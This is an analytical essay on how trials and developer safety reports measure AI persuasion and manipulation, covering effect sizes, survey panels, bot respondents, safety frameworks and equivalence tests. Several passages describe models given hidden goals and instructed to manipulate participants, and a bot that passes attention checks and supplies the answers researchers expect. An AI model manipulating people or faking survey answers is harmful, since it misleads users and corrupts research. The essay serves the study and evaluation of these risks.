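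A pooled figure in SD units also depends on which SD the analyst divides by. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 10.9 points under the usual procedure. Ratings had an SD of 15.6 before the chat and 24.6 after it, because only people with ratings in the upper half of the scale could take part and their ratings spread out after the chat. The fall is 0.70 SD when divided by the SD from before the chat and 0.44 when divided by the SD from after it. Costello and colleagues divided by the average of the two in that experiment, which gives about 0.54. A meta-analysis that mixes these conventions will find variation that comes from the choice of SD rather than from differences in persuasion.

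Pooling trials reduces random error but not a bias they all share. Suppose that in each of nine trials the conversation truly reduces belief by 0.30 SD, and demand adds 0.15 SD to the measured reduction. Each trial then has an expected result of 0.45 SD. If each has a standard error of 0.06, the pooled standard error is 0.02 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.49, which excludes the true effect. Researchers can use a meta-analysis to investigate such a bias only if some trials lack it, for example because they compared two persuaders or measured the outcome in a survey that seemed unrelated.

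Wardle and colleagues, who cite Noels and colleagues (2026) as a comprehensive review of the field, observe that most AI persuasion trials define persuasion as a short-term change in attitude between two surveys. They also note that the treatment varies because the chatbot writes something different for every participant. In transcripts from the original conspiracy trial, they found people who dismissed the AI as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Some resistant participants may end up holding the belief more firmly, and this would not show in a pooled average.

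### Who is answering the survey

The trials often share a source of participants too. In *How a leading AI research organization*, a case study on Prolific's website, Denison (2026) says Prolific recruited over 76,000 people for a persuasion study of 19 AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute gives the same figures for the large British trials in *How do AI models persuade?* If these are the same trials, as they appear to be, much of what is known about AI persuasion comes from one paid panel, and many of its members took part more than once.

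Experienced survey-takers are quicker to work out what a study is about. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, had people do the same 12 experimental tasks twice and found markedly smaller effects the second time. Studies of AI persuasion that use experienced participants will probably underestimate the effect, because someone who has already argued with three chatbots has heard some of the arguments and knows the procedure. An experienced participant who wants to keep a researcher's approval could instead inflate the estimate.

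Inattention can inflate the raw change in ratings while shrinking the difference between the treated and control groups. In a trial that admits only people whose first rating is at least 50 on a 100-point scale, participants who click at random will average 75 on the first rating and 50 on the second, a fall of 25 points even if they read nothing. If they make up a tenth of each group and the conversation lowers everyone else's ratings by 15 points, the average falls by 16 points in the treated group and 2.5 in the control group. The raw change overstates the 15-point effect on attentive participants, and the 13.5-point difference between the groups understates it, because a tenth of the sample could not respond to the treatment.

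Ratings in Costello and colleagues' control group fell by only 1.4 points, so random clickers can have made up no more than about 6% of the group, unless other people's ratings rose. This check would not detect careless participants who repeat their first answer, and they shrink both the raw change and the difference between groups. Researchers can remove inattentive people, but they should test attention before assigning the groups, because if a long argument tires people so much that they fail a later check, removing them leaves the groups no longer comparable.

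About a third of the Prolific participants in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) said they had used a language model to help with written answers. In a persuasion trial, this matters most at the start, when participants give reasons for their view and the AI tailors its case to them. If another chatbot supplied those reasons, the AI ends up rebutting ones the participant may not hold, which probably makes it less persuasive.

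A respondent may also be a bot. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an automated respondent that kept a consistent persona, remembered its earlier answers and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it.

The direction of the bias depends on how the agent behaves. Agents that stick to their persona's opinions would make AI look less persuasive, while agents that give way to a well-made argument or supply the expected result would make it look more persuasive. A control group would not remove this overestimate, because only the treated group hears an argument. If 5% of each group were agents that moved 30 points when argued with and not at all otherwise, a true effect of 3 points among humans, about the size found in the trial with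 US voters, would be measured as 4.35 points.

Attention checks no longer reliably separate people from software, so researchers have to rely more on how they recruit. Panels that invite randomly chosen households, and voter lists like the one Velez and colleagues used, make it harder for one operator to enroll hundreds of agents, though they don't stop a real person from delegating the survey to software. Laboratory studies guard against both problems better. The Hong Kong study has other flaws, but its 53 participants were certainly human, and they spoke their side of the conversation aloud. Researchers running a large online trial could put a few hundred people through the same procedure under supervision and compare the effects. If the online effect were much larger or smaller, they would have reason to suspect the online sample.

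## How AI developers and regulators use this evidence in safety claims

AI companies often publish a safety report when they release a new model, and several of these reports now cover persuasion or manipulation. They can contain three different kinds of claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | What most easily distorts it | Design that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can persuade someone who sits down to talk with it | Demand effects, and a control group that hears no argument | A randomised trial that compares two persuaders on the same side, with some outcomes measured later and away from the study |
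| Deployment: the model does shift the views of its users | Captive attention, short follow-ups, and users choosing how much to chat | A field experiment that randomises how the model behaves during ordinary use |
| Reassurance: the model has no influence large enough to matter | Small samples, insensitive questions and short follow-ups | An equivalence test against a bound set in advance |

Demand effects and captive attention can make a model look more dangerous than it is, while a small sample, a vague question or a trial that ends after one sitting can make it look safer. For example, quoting the effect of the open conversation in the universal basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues as the effect on ordinary users would overstate the danger about tenfold. It would be just as wrong to quote the much smaller effect of covert argument as proof that the model can't persuade.

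### What the published frameworks ask for

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its process for tracking severe risks. The beta version had listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found it "entirely unpersuasive". Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue.

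OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It describes three tiers of capability for the other three risks (cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

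Monitoring is a sensible way to find an influence operation, because a group running hundreds of fake accounts leaves traces that no laboratory trial could predict. But monitoring cannot measure whether conversations change users' minds, because OpenAI's usage logs contain no comparison group to show what those users would have believed without the chatbot.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), defines a critical level at which a model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in severe harm. The company also sets a lower alert threshold to flag models before they reach the critical level. When a model crosses this threshold, the company assesses it more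 closely and prepares a response plan. If the company finds that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the threshold. Google DeepMind describes all of this as exploratory too.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the EU's AI Act and the Code of Practice define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. No ethics committee would let researchers inflict significant harm on volunteers to test a model, so any trial has to use a mild substitute, such as the loss of a bonus of a few pounds.

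The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has published evidence from human participants, in the large British trials by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Anthropic published an early developer study in April 2024, in which people rated a claim, read a short argument written by a person or a Claude model, and rated the claim again. To check for demand effects and noise, the researchers also had people read arguments against undisputed facts. This control was useful, but people who hold firm on an undisputed fact might still change their stated opinion to please a researcher. The study tested only single messages, from models that are now long out of date. Anthropic's more recent figures on how often people discuss elections with Claude measure exposure, but a claim about deployment also requires evidence of how those conversations affect people.

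### A word game as evidence of safety

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains a reassurance claim that rests on no human participants at all. The test is MakeMeSay, a game created by OpenAI. One model has 15 turns to get another model to say a secret codeword, without saying the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4.

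xAI reasons that a model which does badly on a "particularly simple" test of manipulation is unlikely to pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. That follows only if a model needs the skills of the game in order to change a person's mind. It probably doesn't. Steering a conversation towards a hidden word is a different task from making a good case about housing policy, and the trials with people suggest that much of AI's persuasive effect comes from supplying facts and evidence. A later model in the same family, Grok 4.5, did shift political opinions in Orchinik and Rand's experiment.

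### Google DeepMind's tests with people

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has much better evidence. The company recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific. Some talked with a model instructed to argue for a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Everyone gave an opinion before and after, and then had the chance to sign a petition or donate to a cause.

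Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, outperformed the flashcards on most measures. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level, partly because its results were not close to the alert threshold. It also reported no statistically significant difference between the two models.

The comparison between models is weak reassurance. Suppose 421 people talked with each model and about 30% of them signed a petition. The margin of error on the difference would be about 6 percentage points, so the study could have missed an increase from 30% to 35% with the newer model. The report is unclear about whether 421 is the total for each model or for both. If it is for both, the margin would be nearly 9 points. Undetected increases of this size could add up over successive models, although the comparison with flashcards should eventually reveal them.

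The alert threshold is the more relevant test, but readers can't apply it themselves because the company reports the result without the number. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for the next version, gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes of belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and states that this is below the threshold. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio compares the two groups:

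> odds ratio = odds in the AI group / odds in the flashcard group

The same odds ratio can describe very different amounts of persuasion. If 5% of the flashcard group changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 means that about 16% of the AI group did. If 20% of the flashcard group changed their minds, it means that about 47% of the AI group did. A reader needs both percentages, the margin of error and the threshold to judge whether 3.6 is reassuring.

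### Ten thousand people in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues expanded this method into nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and food supplements. About a third of participants read one-sided cards. Another third talked for at least five turns with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. The rest talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but was not instructed to manipulate, and was told not to deceive or invent information.

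The behavioural tasks were unusually varied. Depending on the topic, participants could sign a petition, donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake a bonus on their chosen investments, pay for a supplement trial or ask to see an adviser. Participants didn't learn until the end that the organisations and products were fictitious.

Beliefs responded more consistently than behaviour. All six belief measures (two for each topic) differed between the groups, but only two of the six behavioural measures did. Those two were petition signing in the policy studies and staking the bonus in the investment studies.

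The petition result depends partly on the opinion slider. The researchers offered each person a petition that matched their final rating, and counted a signature as a success for the AI only if it supported the AI's side. Suppose half of all participants sign whatever petition they see. If 50% of the card group and 60% of the AI group finish on the AI's side, the success rates are 25% and 30%. The AI then appears to have changed behaviour, although people in both groups were equally willing to sign. If politeness moved some sliders past the midpoint, it would also raise the number of signatures counted as successes. Offering everyone both petitions would avoid this.

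This control group has an advantage over the usual one, which chats about cats and dogs, because it also read a one-sided case. Both groups could therefore guess which answer the study was promoting, though perhaps more easily after a conversation. But the results depend on how persuasive the cards were. The AI had the least effect on choices of supplement, and when it was not instructed to manipulate people, it strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did. However, the supplement cards were presented as reviews from a focus group and were more persuasive than the cards on other topics, which the researchers acknowledge may explain part of the result. A developer therefore could not safely conclude from this result that the model has little influence on health decisions.

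Comparing the two groups that talked with an AI gives better protection against demand effects, since both faced an AI that was arguing for a side. An AI judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not. Yet outcomes often did not differ detectably between these groups, with some exceptions, such as more reversals of preference about supplements when the model had the instruction. Most of the AI's advantage over the cards seems to have come from the conversation itself and not from the manipulative techniques, but the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two AI groups was small enough to ignore.

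The researchers also found clear differences between countries, especially between India and the other two, and warn that results from one place may not apply in another. The warning is sensible, but their test combined the card and AI groups, so it can only show that people in India signed or paid more often overall. To show that the AI influenced them more, the researchers would need to compare the gap between the AI and card groups in each country.

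| | xAI, Grok 4.20 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | None | 610 | 10,101 |
| Comparison | An earlier model | Flashcards and an earlier model | One-sided cards, and an AI without the instruction to manipulate |
| Follow-up | None | None reported | None, as all outcomes come from one session |
| Behavioural outcome | Another model says a codeword | Petition or donation | Petitions, payments and requests for advice |
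| Preregistration | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned in the main text |
| Exposure in ordinary use | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

These evaluations can support a claim about capability, and the largest does so fairly well, but none measures what happens to users of a released product. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the large study, King (2026) calls it a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but rightly adds that the laboratory results "do not necessarily predict real-world behaviors". The company has released the study materials, so other researchers could repeat the experiment and add a follow-up.

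### Replacing people with simulated users

Developers also test models on simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person. These tests are cheap and fast, and no human participant risks being misled. In Google DeepMind's tests with simulated users, Gemini 3 Pro tried manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Simulated users can be useful for studying what a model attempts, but the simulation still affects the result. Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative techniques in simulated conversations than in real ones, probably because simulated users behave differently. If a simulated user argues at length where a real one would type "ok", the model may try harder to persuade them.

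Researchers lose much more when they use simulated users to measure whether persuasion works. A simulated user has no opinion formed over years, no money to give up and no chance to forget the argument over the following week. It may also produce a kind of demand effect. Westwood's automated survey respondent could infer a researcher's hypothesis and answer accordingly. A model playing a voter may likewise report being persuaded because characters in such scenes usually are, or report no change because its instructions describe a stubborn voter. Researchers can't tell which way the result is biased unless they run the same test on people.

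A hundred thousand simulated conversations would give an estimate with a tiny margin of error, but that estimate could still be wrong for people. To find out whether simulations are good enough for screening, researchers could test perhaps 20 versions of a chatbot on both people and simulated users. If the rankings agreed, simulations could help choose which versions to test on people, but they still would not show how large the effect on people was.

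AI judges have a similar limitation. Akbulut and colleagues checked theirs against human ratings only for conversations about public policy, so they have no counts of manipulative techniques for the investment studies, where the AI had its largest effects. Other tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade users on topics that are uncontroversially harmful. This is reassuring about refusals, but it doesn't measure how persuasive either model would be if someone bypassed them, or on an ordinary political topic where it had no reason to refuse.

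### How to support a claim of reassurance

Google DeepMind and OpenAI already have a suitable principle for handling uncertain evidence. If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies precautions as though the model had. OpenAI reports having done the same when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. For persuasion, ruling something out means showing that the plausible effects are all smaller than the one that would cause concern, which a finding of "no statistically significant difference" does not show.

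An equivalence test can support a claim that any average effect is too small to matter. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter and preregister it as the bound. They then run the trial and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the effect. If the whole interval lies within the bound in both directions, they can claim that any average effect is smaller than the bound. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, one in each direction, each with a 5% error rate.

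Suppose a trial estimates that a chatbot had no effect on opinions, with a standard error of 0.05 SD. The interval is

> 0 ± 1.645 × 0.05 = −0.08 to +0.08 SD

The trial rules out effects above 0.1 SD, but not an effect of 0.05 SD. How much an effect of that size matters depends on the issue. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint between two sides, a shift of 0.1 SD moves about 4 people in 100 across the midpoint, and a shift of 0.05 SD moves about 2. In a close election, 2 in 100 would matter if most voters had the conversation. A developer who sets the bound at 0.1 SD is accepting any smaller effect, and should justify that choice before seeing the data.

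The example also involved luck, because the estimate was exactly zero. With a standard error of 0.05 SD, the estimate has to fall within 0.018 SD of zero to pass. A chatbot with no effect would pass only about 28% of the time. The next table gives the approximate sample size needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero.

| Bound (SD) | People per group, asked only afterwards | People per group, also asked beforehand (r = 0.8) |
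|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,700 | 620 |
| 0.05 | 6,900 | 2,500 |
| 0.02 | 43,000 | 15,000 |

The samples in the last column may be too small, because asking beforehand reduced the measured effect by about a fifth in the survey experiments by Jordan and colleagues. A real effect of 0.10 SD could therefore be measured as only 0.08 SD. To exclude it, cautious researchers would use a bound of 0.08 SD and recruit about 960 people per group.

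An unreliable questionnaire can make an equivalence test easier to pass. If half of the variation in answers is random noise, a real shift of 0.10 SD in opinion shows up as only about 0.07 SD. Researchers should therefore show that their questions can detect persuasion, by including a group that receives a treatment known to change opinions. Velez and colleagues did this with their open conversation, so insensitive questions can't explain the small covert effect.

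By the same standard, their covert result would pass with a bound of 0.1 SD but not 0.05 SD, since its 90% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.063. The interval also excludes zero, so the result can support both the claim that the chatbot influenced people and the claim that its influence was below 0.1 SD. The conclusion would hold only for the average user, on that issue, with that instruction and over those eight weeks.

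### Acting before the long trials are finished

There is a serious case for using a flawed test that takes a week instead of waiting a year for evidence of this quality. Google DeepMind published its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was out by October. A trial of Gemini 3 Pro with a six-month follow-up would have ended after the next version was released. Developers who insisted on long trials would always be making decisions about a product that people no longer used, and any harm would continue in the meantime.

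The argument is convincing for precautions. If a single-session trial shows that a model is far more persuasive than the last one, the developer has good reason to add safeguards immediately, even though demand effects may account for part of the increase. An unnecessary safeguard does harm too, since the same persuasiveness can help people give up conspiracy theories, but the developer can remove the safeguard when better evidence arrives.

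A shortage of time is a reason to act under uncertainty, but it is a much less convincing reason to offer reassurance, because the uncertainty remains. A developer with only a week can still publish the uncertainty interval, name the effects it could not rule out, and leave the question of lasting influence open.

Long trials can also span several models. A company could randomly assign consenting users to different policies, such as whether the chatbot may volunteer opinions on political topics, and keep the assignment in place while it upgrades the underlying model. After six months, it would know how the policy affected people across several versions. It could not attribute the effect to any one version, and the next model might behave differently. But it would have measured the effect on its users over those months, which a series of ten-minute trials cannot do.
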